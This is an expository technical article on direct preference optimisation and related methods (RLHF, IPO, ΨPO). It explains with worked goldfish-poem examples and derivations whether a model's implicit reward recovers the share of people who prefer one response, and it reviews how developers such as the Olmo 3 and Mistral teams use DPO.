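# Preference optimisation with implicit rewards, and whether it recovers what a population prefers

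## Preference data and what it would mean to recover a population's preference

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and training makes responses like the chosen one more probable relative to responses like the rejected one. The older method of this kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model that scores responses, and then trains the language model to score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argued that DPO is prone to overfitting and proposed a related method, identity preference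 optimisation (IPO).

A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward. We can use the model's probabilities to compute a score for any response, and use two scores to compute the probability that people prefer one response to the other. If that probability is 80%, we can ask whether 80% of people would choose that response. This is only one of several ways a model can reflect what people prefer, and they do not imply one another.

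### Prompts, pairs and labels

In *Lecture 8* of a course on language-model training, Lambert gives the example of two chatbots that were each asked, in February 2025, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. In one of the poems, the goldfish swims in circles round a small bowl and expects new joys every day. There is no correct answer to which poem is better. Readers will differ, and most could choose within half a minute, though few could write down a rule for scoring goldfish poems.

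The request is the prompt, x. The two poems are a response pair, y and y'. The person who chooses is an annotator, and the choice is the label. A preference dataset is a list of records, each with a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. Developers like the format because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, relative judgements are often easier to collect than good demonstrations. But a label records only which poem won, not by how much or how many other people would have chosen the same way.

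Given a prompt, the language model assigns a probability to every possible response. This distribution is the policy, π(y | x). Training starts from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model, and the methods all measure how far the policy has moved from it.

### From one label to a population

Suppose that 80 out of every 100 people would choose poem A over poem B. Azar and colleagues define the population preference probability in just this way:

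p*(y ≻ y' | x) = E_h[ 1 if person h prefers y to y' given x, and 0 otherwise ]

The expectation is over people h, so the only randomness is in who is asked. For the goldfish poems, p* is 0.8. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that connects language-model training with the mathematics of voting. They also warn about the word "population", because the labels come from a small group of annotators, while developers want the result to hold for a much larger group of users. The p* for contract annotators is a different quantity from the p* for everyone who might ask for a poem.

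The same reader might also choose A before lunch and B after it. The formula above can't represent this because it gives each person a fixed preference. Other models give each person i a private reward for each response and let that person choose at random, with better odds for the response that has the higher reward. The population probability is then an average of individual choice probabilities, which mixes disagreement between people with inconsistency within each person. Halpern and colleagues stress how much this average can hide. If p* is 0.5, everyone may be indifferent and choose at random, or half the population may love A while the other half can't stand it. One comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, although either poem will do in the first and any choice disappoints half the readers in the second. Rafailov and colleagues make the simpler assumption that a single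 hidden reward generates all the labels, so that disagreement is just noise around a common standard.

We only observe p* through the labels in a dataset, each of which favours y with probability p* and y' otherwise. The share of a pair's labels that favour y is the empirical preference estimate, p̂. When a pair has a single label, p̂ is either 1 or 0, and both values are wrong for the goldfish poems. Even with three annotators, p̂ is often 1, because when p* is 0.8 all three choose A about 51% of the time (0.8³ = 0.512). Azar and colleagues use the same figures, a true preference of 0.8 and an estimate of 1, to explain why they distrust DPO on small samples.

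It also matters which responses the annotators get to compare. The distribution that supplies them is the sampling distribution, μ. In the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues both responses come from the model that later serves as reference policy, but developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. Given μ, one can define the average win probability of a response, p*(y ≻ μ): the chance that a random person prefers it to a response drawn at random from μ. (In voting theory this is the Borda score.)

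A response's average win probability depends both on people's preferences and on μ, the distribution from which the competing responses are drawn. Azar and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first beats the second 99% of the time but beats each of the other two only 25% of the time, while the fourth beats every rival 75% of the time. If μ draws all four equally often, and a response ties with itself, the fourth has an average win probability of 0.69 and the first only 0.50. Now suppose people's preferences stay the same, but μ draws the second response nine times in ten and shares the remaining tenth equally among the other three. The first response then overtakes the fourth, with an average of 0.92 against 0.74.

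### Scores and the RLHF objective

With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, far too many to label when the responses are texts. Most methods therefore assume that the pairwise probabilities come from one score per response. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the assumption precise:

p*(y ≻ y' | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is a scalar reward and σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A reward gap of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) gives the higher-reward response odds of four to one, or a probability of 0.8. Certainty would require an infinite gap. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged.

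The model is more restrictive than it looks. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.8, the odds multiply, so the model requires them to prefer A to C with probability 16/17, or about 0.94. Real populations need not fit this pattern, and their majority preferences can even form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank three poems A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. As Halpern and colleagues point out about such cycles, each person's preferences are consistent. Yet no set of scores can reproduce the majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

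RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit its reward model and then trains the policy on it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter, describes the loop: the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the frozen reference model assigns its own probability to the same text, which shows how far the policy has drifted. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

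KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy considers unlikely. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, a policy that writes A 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.19, and a policy that always writes A has a divergence of 0.69. The RLHF objective sets this cost against the reward:

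maximise over π: E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), averaged over prompts

Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the usual grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and that a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. So the best policy under this objective is always a compromise between what people like and what the reference policy already did, and a larger β keeps it closer to the reference policy.

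Notation for this weight varies. Azar and colleagues call it τ, while Halpern and colleagues use β for its inverse. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with DPO coefficients between 0.05 and 2 but reported their reciprocals, so that a larger number would mean stronger pressure from the preferences. Anyone comparing values of β across papers should check the convention first.

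### Four meanings of recovery

In one sense, a model recovers the population's preference when its implied preference probability matches the population's, which is 0.8 for the goldfish poems. DPO treats β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) as the implicit reward of a response. The implicit reward of A minus that of B is the margin, and the logistic function turns the margin into a probability. Rafailov and colleagues derived this expression and showed that it equals p* for the optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry model. Computing the probability requires the policy, the reference model and both poems, and users never see the result.

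A more modest aim is for the policy to give the more popular response the higher probability. Researchers measure this with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy does so. If A is the more popular response, a policy that writes A with probability 0.0002 and B with probability 0.0001 counts as correct, and so does one that writes A almost always. Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealised setting, with unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value, ranking responses by the ratio π/π_ref under the optimal RLHF policy puts them in order of average win probability. Ranking them by raw probability may give a different order, so the RLHF objective does not guarantee even the modest aim.

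Another possible goal is proportional output, where the policy writes A 80% of the time if 80% of people prefer A, so that its answers resemble a sample of the population's. Whether this is desirable depends on the question. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should know about a misconception that 50% of people hold, but should certainly not assert it in 50% of its answers on the subject. The case for proportional output is stronger for goldfish poems or contested matters of value.

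Proportional output also needs more information than p* provides when there are more than two responses. Suppose half of one population ranks three poems A-B-C and the other half ranks them C-B-A, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations, so their pairwise probabilities are identical. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of the people in the second, so a policy that should write each poem as often as people rank it first would need different frequencies for the two.

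Finally, one may want the policy to write responses that people prefer to the alternatives as often as possible. The win rate of one policy against another is the probability that a random person prefers a response from the first to a response from the second, so it depends on the opponent. Azar and colleagues use the sampling distribution as the opponent and add the KL penalty. In Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Halpern and colleagues describe, the goal is instead a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. With two poems and no penalty, the best policy always writes A, whatever the opponent, so the 20% who prefer B never get it.

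A small example shows how much these aims can differ. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, p* = 0.8 in favour of A, the reference policy writes A only 10% of the time, and β = 1. The table gives four policies and their win rates against the reference policy, counting half a win when both write the same poem.

| Policy | How often it writes A | Implied preference probability for A | Win rate against the reference policy |
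|---|---|---|---|
| Implied probability equals p* | 31% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Writes A somewhat more often than B | 60% | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Output proportional to support | 80% | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Always writes A | 100% | 1.00 | 0.77 |

An implied probability of 0.8 means odds of 4:1, so with β = 1 training has to multiply the policy's odds of writing A by four. For the policy in the top row, those odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9. Its implied preference probability is then exactly right, but it still writes the less popular poem 69% of the time, so it fails on order, proportion and winning. The other three policies put the poems in the right order but overstate how many people prefer A.

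Changing β changes the policy's behaviour but not the implied probability. At β = 0.5, the odds of A over B must rise sixteenfold to give the same 0.8, and the policy writes A 64% of the time. At β = 0.1, they must rise about a millionfold, and B all but disappears. All three policies recover p* perfectly in the sense that Rafailov and colleagues derived, yet a user would see very different proportions of A and B from each. The distinction between implied probability and output frequency is easy to miss when the reference policy writes A and B equally often and β is 1, because the odds then rise from 1 to 1 up to 4 to 1 and both quantities are 0.8.

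With two responses, matching the population's proportions conflicts with winning as often as possible, whatever the choice of β or reference policy. If 20% of people prefer B, a policy that writes B 20% of the time wins less often than one that always writes A. The two aims agree only when everyone prefers the same response, or when opinion splits exactly in half and every policy therefore wins equally often.

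### Where developers use DPO

DPO has been a standard tool since late 2023. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the earlier models whose developers used DPO or a variant. Developers of the largest closed models mostly keep their training recipes secret, so the well-documented cases are open models, in which DPO is usually one of several training stages.

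Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best documented example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, largely with rewards that a program can verify. For the reasoning models, the DPO stage uses 200,000 prompts. A large model, Qwen3 32B, writes the chosen response to each prompt, and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, writes the rejected response. For the models that answer without a reasoning trace, the team added pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and multi-turn conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this mixture contains 125,000 pairs that match a large model's response against a small model's, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

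In a large-against-small pair, the label depends on which model wrote each response, not on a human annotator's choice. This makes p̂ equal to 1 by construction, and any p* behind it rests on the presumption that most people would prefer the larger model's response. Ettinger and colleagues treat preference tuning as contrastive learning that improves capability, a purpose that doesn't require the implied probabilities to match public opinion. They found that further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning traces made their model worse, while preference tuning on pairs that set the same kind of trace against a much weaker one made it better. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score rose from 57.6% to 62.7% during the DPO stage.

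Newer models are still trained with DPO. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, trained AMD's 16-billion-parameter model with the same sequence of fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, using Olmo 3's reasoning pairs for the DPO stage. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, put DPO after reinforcement learning and before a final alignment stage.

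The French company Mistral uses an online version of DPO, which *Ministral 3* (2026) describes as the last training stage for both the instruction-following and the reasoning models. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, so the sampling distribution changes as the policy trains. A separate reward model estimates the probability that one response beats the other, and Mistral's engineers calibrate that probability and use it in the DPO loss in place of a winner and a loser. The developers of the vision-language model Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium do much the same. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) explains that when the reward model gives one response only a 55% chance of beating the other, the policy is trained towards a correspondingly weak preference. Of the current recipes, these come closest to training on something like p*, but the probability is a reward model's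 estimate, and its accuracy as a measure of any population's preference depends on whose comparisons the reward model was trained on.

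## The case that direct preference optimisation recovers the preference probability

The paper that introduced DPO is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. In it, Rafailov and colleagues argue that a policy trained on comparisons already contains the scores that a separate reward model would have learned, and that it is the best possible policy for those scores. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the scores also recover the preference probability p*. The argument uses algebra to derive a reward from a policy, and a property of logarithmic loss to show that the fitted reward is the right one.

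### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Dividing that objective by −β gives a quantity to minimise for each prompt:

E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y) / β ]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β). These products are positive but don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), which is known as the partition function, makes them a proper distribution:

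π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the unique optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes π_r as the reference policy tilted by the exponentiated reward.

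This formula was well known before DPO, and it is awkward to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues used it in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. If π* is the optimal policy for the population's true reward, then

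p*(y ≻ y' | x) = σ( β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − β log( π*(y' | x) / π_ref(y' | x) ) )

The earlier goldfish example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that writes A 10% of the time, illustrates the cancellation. Rewards of log 4 (about 1.39) for A and 0 for B make p* equal to 0.8. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the reward gives 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for A and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for B. Z is therefore 1.3, and the optimal policy writes A with probability 0.4/1.3, or 31%. The implicit rewards computed from this policy are log(0.308/0.1) = 1.12 for A and log(0.692/0.9) = −0.26 for B. Both are lower than the original rewards by log 1.3 = 0.26, but the gap between them is still 1.39, so the logistic function still gives 0.8.

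We don't know π*, so DPO puts the policy in training in its place and chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most likely. With y_w for the response that won and y_l for the one that lost, the loss is

L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

This is logistic regression with the margin as the predictor. Training needs no reward model and no sampling from the policy, which accounts for much of DPO's appeal. Most later variants change some part of this expression. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they alter the data, the learning framework, the constraint that ties the policy to the reference, or a property of the model such as its bias towards long answers.

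The derivation treats a whole response as one choice, but a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) repeats the derivation with a reward for each token and arrives at the same loss. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the only leftover term, the value of the prompt, cancels just as Z(x) did.

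### Why training settles at p*

The gradient of the loss shows what each label does to the policy. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ) ]

Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with a weight equal to the probability that the policy currently assigns to the opposite label. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every implicit reward margin is zero and every label has a weight of one half. As the policy changes, labels that contradict its predictions have much more effect than labels it already predicts with confidence.

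Suppose 100 people have compared the two poems, 80 of them chose A, and the policy's margin has reached 1.39. Each of the 80 labels for A now has a weight of 0.2, for a total of 16. Each of the 20 labels for B has a weight of 0.8, which also totals 16. The two groups cancel, so the policy stops changing. At a smaller margin the labels for A would have more total weight, and at a larger one the labels for B would. The two groups always balance at the margin where the implied preference probability equals the share of labels for A.

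The weighting also helps keep the model coherent. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's without this weighting. On a summarisation task, unlikelihood training produced nonsense, including a summary that consisted mostly of the word "when".

Statisticians have a general name for losses with this balance point. If q is the probability that a model gives to A, its expected log loss on one new label is

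−p* log q − (1 − p*) log(1 − q)

and this is smallest at q = p*. With p* = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.50 at q = 0.8, 0.59 at q = 0.6 and 0.64 at q = 0.95, so overconfidence costs as surely as timidity. A loss is strictly proper when only the true probability minimises it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, place DPO in the theory of such losses, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1971. They argue that DPO rests on two separate foundations, a model of how people choose (Bradley–Terry) and a loss that rewards honest probabilities, and that designers can change either one without the other.

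With a strictly proper loss, nobody has to observe p* directly. A single label records only a win or a loss, but the average over many labels from different people gives information about the share who prefer one response to the other. Azar and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of DPO, accept that if p* follows the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted probability converges to p* as the dataset grows.

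### Rewards that a policy can express

The first theorem of Rafailov and colleagues shows that DPO can express every pattern of preference that a reward model can, even though a policy's probabilities must add up to one and a reward model can output any number.

In "Direct Preference Optimization", two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy, since dividing by Z(x) cancels the difference. Theorem 1 states that every class of equivalent rewards contains one that can be written as β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, provided β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class produces this one. For the goldfish poems, this turns rewards of 1.39 and 0 into 1.12 and −0.26.

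The class contains only one such reward. If there were two, differing by f(x), their policies would differ by a factor of exp(f(x)/β). The probabilities in each policy must sum to one, so the factor must be 1 and f(x) must be zero. This requirement therefore only selects one member of each class, and no Bradley–Terry preference is lost. *From r to Q* extends the result to rewards for individual tokens. However, the theorem is about policies in general, and a particular network may be unable to represent the required policy.

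### The conditions

Put together, these results support a precise statement. The policy that minimises the DPO loss has implied preference probabilities equal to p* if:

- p* follows the Bradley–Terry model;
- the comparisons cover all the responses we want to ask about;
- there are unlimited labels, drawn from the population in question;
- the policy can represent any distribution over responses;
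- training reaches the exact minimum of the loss.

No real training run meets all five conditions, and most of the dispute over DPO is about how much that matters. Azar and colleagues' main objection, for instance, concerns the third condition, because when a pair has only one label, the balance point is a preference probability of 1.

Even infinite data don't let DPO recover preferences about responses that annotators never compare. Suppose there are three poems, the reference policy writes each equally often, β is 1, and annotators only ever compare A with B, preferring A 80% of the time. To minimise the loss, the policy must write A four times as often as B, but it can do so with very different probabilities for C. One such policy never writes C, and another writes C 95% of the time, A 4% and B 1%. Both imply the right probability for A against B, but the probabilities they imply for A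 against C aren't based on anyone's preferences. The appendix to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that minimising the DPO loss on an infinite dataset still leaves the policy undetermined on responses outside the data. Azar and colleagues give a three-response example for their own IPO loss, so the weakness isn't peculiar to DPO.

Annotators do not need to compare every pair of responses, as long as a chain of comparisons connects any two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, margins add up, so comparisons of A with B and of B with C also determine the margin between A and C.

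*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it reaches the optimal policy. Global coverage means that, for some constant C, no policy makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference policy does. Online RLHF has a weaker requirement, because it needs this bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. RLHF samples from the current policy as it trains, so it can measure and penalise drift wherever the policy moves, while DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset. The paper also shows that under partial coverage a DPO policy can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises that divergence.

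A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so a finite C always exists. But some text must have a reference probability no greater than one divided by the number of possible texts, and a policy could assign all its probability to that text. C is therefore at least as large as the number of possible texts, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless in practice. Any success DPO has on responses outside its data must come from how networks generalise.

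### The ratio between policy and preference

Rearranging the expression for p* gives the relation between what people prefer and what the optimal policy writes:

π*(y | x) / π*(y' | x) = ( π_ref(y | x) / π_ref(y' | x) ) · ( p* / (1 − p*) )^(1/β)

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use this identity in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* to work out what perfectly executed DPO or RLHF would produce. The resulting model's odds of writing y rather than y' are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the 1/β power of the population's odds of preferring y to y'.

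This accounts for the earlier goldfish figures. At β = 1 the reference odds of 1:9 become 4:9, so the policy still favours the less popular poem, and at β = 0.5 they become 16:9. The implied probability is 0.8 in both cases. The policy favours A only when β is below log 4/log 9, or about 0.63. With β fixed at 1, it would favour A only if more than 90% of people preferred A.

The next table applies the identity to other levels of support, with the same reference policy. The implied preference probability equals p* in every cell.

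| Share of people who prefer A (p*) | Policy writes A, β = 1 | Policy writes A, β = 0.5 | Policy writes A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. At that setting, a 60% majority for poem A raises its share of the policy's output from 10% to 86%. Someone who saw only the output would badly overestimate the size of the majority.

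Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish reward accuracy, which measures whether the winner has the higher implicit reward, from ranking accuracy, which measures whether it has the higher probability. The case that DPO recovers p* concerns implicit rewards, but Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive samples from π, not from π/π_ref. Both sides accept the identity but disagree about what DPO is for.

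### An objection to the equivalence with RLHF

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation contains a hidden assumption. They say that substituting the optimal policy into the Bradley–Terry model is valid only if that policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. This requires log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) > −( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )/β, and they claim that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives whenever this condition fails. The condition fails for the goldfish poems at β = 1, where the left side is −2.20 and the right side is −1.39.

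The algebra uses only the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy, so it doesn't depend on this assumption. The cancellation also works when the optimal policy favours B. In the example, both methods give odds of 4:9.

The flaw is in the proof that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, shift some probability from the loser to the winner, and observe that the DPO loss falls. But they count the pair only as a win for A, as though everyone had chosen it. If the labels of the 20% who chose B are included, the same shift raises the expected loss, for example from 0.50 to 0.64 when the implied probability moves from 0.8 to 0.95. Even if every label did favour A, the shift would lower the loss whether or not their condition held, so the fall in loss doesn't show whether the condition holds.

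Their practical complaint still holds, because a DPO run can lower its loss, and even reach the exact optimum, while the policy still writes the less popular response more often. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimum has the same property, since it is the best compromise between reward and KL penalty. Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation, adds a term to the RLHF objective that favours the winner's raw probability. In their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat requests, against 28.9% for DPO. The drawback is that the margin now exceeds the reward gap, so passing it through the logistic function overstates p* unless one first subtracts the excess.

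### Populations that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model

Azar and colleagues proved in their Proposition 4 that DPO and RLHF agree under weaker assumptions than Rafailov and colleagues had used. The proposition doesn't require p* to follow the Bradley–Terry model, only that some finite reward function minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, even if that reward fits the population's preferences badly.

The proof pairs each reward r with its optimal policy π_r. Every policy with full support is in turn optimal for its own implicit reward. The Bradley–Terry loss of r equals the DPO loss of π_r, because both depend on the same reward differences between responses. So if r has the lowest possible Bradley–Terry loss, no policy can have a lower DPO loss than π_r; otherwise that policy's implicit reward would have a lower Bradley–Terry loss than r. Fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy against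 it therefore gives the same result as running DPO.

The two methods then share an optimum, but its implied probabilities are those of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, which need not be p*. Suppose 80% of people prefer poem A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the first two preferences would imply that 94% prefer A to C. The best-fitting model ranks the poems correctly but gets all three probabilities wrong, giving about 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.87 for A over C.

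Cyclic preferences cause a larger error. In the three-poem cycle described earlier, where each majority is two-thirds, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, so every implied probability is 0.5 and both DPO and RLHF leave the reference policy unchanged. The fit also depends on how often each pair is sampled, because more frequent pairs get more weight. If annotators compared A with B far more often than the other pairs in the cycle, the fitted reward would favour A over B.

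The condition that a finite minimiser exists excludes cases such as a response that wins every comparison, whose reward would have to be infinite. Such cases are common in datasets with one label per pair, though they are corner cases in theory. The argument for IPO starts from them.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. They compared it mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF at the time.

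In the first task, GPT-2-large continued the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to choose the better one in each of the six possible pairs. They then did 22 training runs across several methods and settings, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO, and plotted the reward each policy earned against its KL divergence from the reference. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had access to the classifier's scores.

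This is good evidence that DPO optimises the RLHF objective efficiently. It is not evidence about shares of opinion, because the classifier always chose the more positive text, so p* was 0 or 1 for every pair. The setting also does not meet the condition in Proposition 4, because one continuation of each opening beat all the others.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. It used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with human comparisons from an earlier project and β = 0.5. GPT-4 judged the results against summaries written by people. When the models always generated the most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. PPO's performance fell sharply when its outputs were sampled more randomly, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

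The third task used 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness and the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. The responses had come from an unknown model, so the team built a reference policy by fine-tuning Pythia on the winning responses. Among the methods that need little compute, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's winning responses. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

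These win rates are weak evidence about p*, though they are evidence that people, or at least GPT-4, liked what the models wrote. A model that always chooses its most probable next token produces the same text whether that token is slightly or much more probable than the alternatives, so two policies can have identical win rates and very different implied probabilities. A policy that matches p* perfectly can also win less often than one that exaggerates every majority, as the goldfish example showed.

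The results also depended on the judge and the wording of the question. Rafailov and colleagues asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a technical background, to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's, and the volunteers chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but 47% when it asked only which summary covered the main points better.

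The same study gives some indication of how divided opinion was. When two volunteers judged the same pair of DPO and PPO summaries, they agreed 65% of the time. If opinion had split in the same proportion on every pair, p* would be about 0.77 for the more popular summary, which is close to the goldfish figure and far from unanimity. Rafailov and colleagues did not compare their models' implied probabilities with the volunteers' votes. Two votes per pair would have been too few for a useful comparison on individual pairs, since p̂ could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

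## The case for optimising the preference probability itself

DPO's guarantees all depend on a reward, and that reward must be infinite for a response that wins every comparison. Azar and colleagues start from the preference probability p* instead. They pick a function Ψ that never decreases, apply it to p*, and put the result where RLHF has its reward:

maximise over π: E_{y∼π, y'∼μ}[ Ψ( p*(y ≻ y' | x) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), averaged over prompts

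They call this Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. The policy writes y, the sampling distribution μ supplies a rival y', and Ψ determines how much a given level of support is worth. Let g(y) be the average of Ψ(p*(y ≻ y' | x)) over rivals. Then g takes the place of the reward, and the optimal policy has the same form as in RLHF:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( g(y) / β )

### Log-odds or plain probability

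ΨPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO if Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ), and p* follows the Bradley–Terry model. Ψ(p*(y ≻ y')) then equals r(y) − r(y'), and averaging over rivals y' leaves r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. If p* doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds ΨPO and DPO can differ.

IPO sets Ψ to the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The score g(y) is then the average win probability p*(y ≻ μ), and the objective is the policy's win rate against the sampling distribution, minus the KL penalty.

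Log-odds and the identity weight gains in support very differently. Under log-odds, a rise from 50% to 80% in the share of people who prefer a response adds 1.39 to its score, and so does a rise from 95% to 98.7%. Under the identity, the first rise adds 0.30 and the second adds 0.037. Azar and colleagues doubt that a response almost everyone already prefers should gain so much from winning over a few more people.

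Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give an independent argument for objectives of this type. They require any score for a language model to meet two conditions. When the model and the one it is compared with each have only one possible response, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. When either has several, the score must weight each response by how often it occurs. They prove that only win rates meet both conditions, with or without an increasing function such as Ψ applied to each preference probability. This supports ΨPO in general, but it doesn't favour the identity over log-odds as the choice of Ψ.

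### How unanimous labels defeat the KL penalty

Suppose every label on a pair favours y over y'. The log-odds are then infinite and remain infinite when divided by β, so the optimal policy gives y' zero probability, however large β is. Likewise, the DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Labels are usually unanimous because most preference datasets have only one per pair.

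Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less from this because engineers regularise its reward model. Infinite scores would fit such labels best, but regularisation keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty can still hold the policy close to the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. With the identity function, scores always lie between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(1/β). *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) repeats the argument when explaining IPO, which is the basis for one of its training methods.

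The argument applies to the exact minimum of the loss, but real training runs stop well before reaching it. To reach an implied preference probability of 0.99, DPO must multiply the policy's odds by 99^(1/β), which is 99 at β = 1 and about 10^20 at β = 0.1. A run that stops early can therefore end closer to the reference policy when β is large, though β doesn't affect where an endless run would finish. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can reduce the overfitting.

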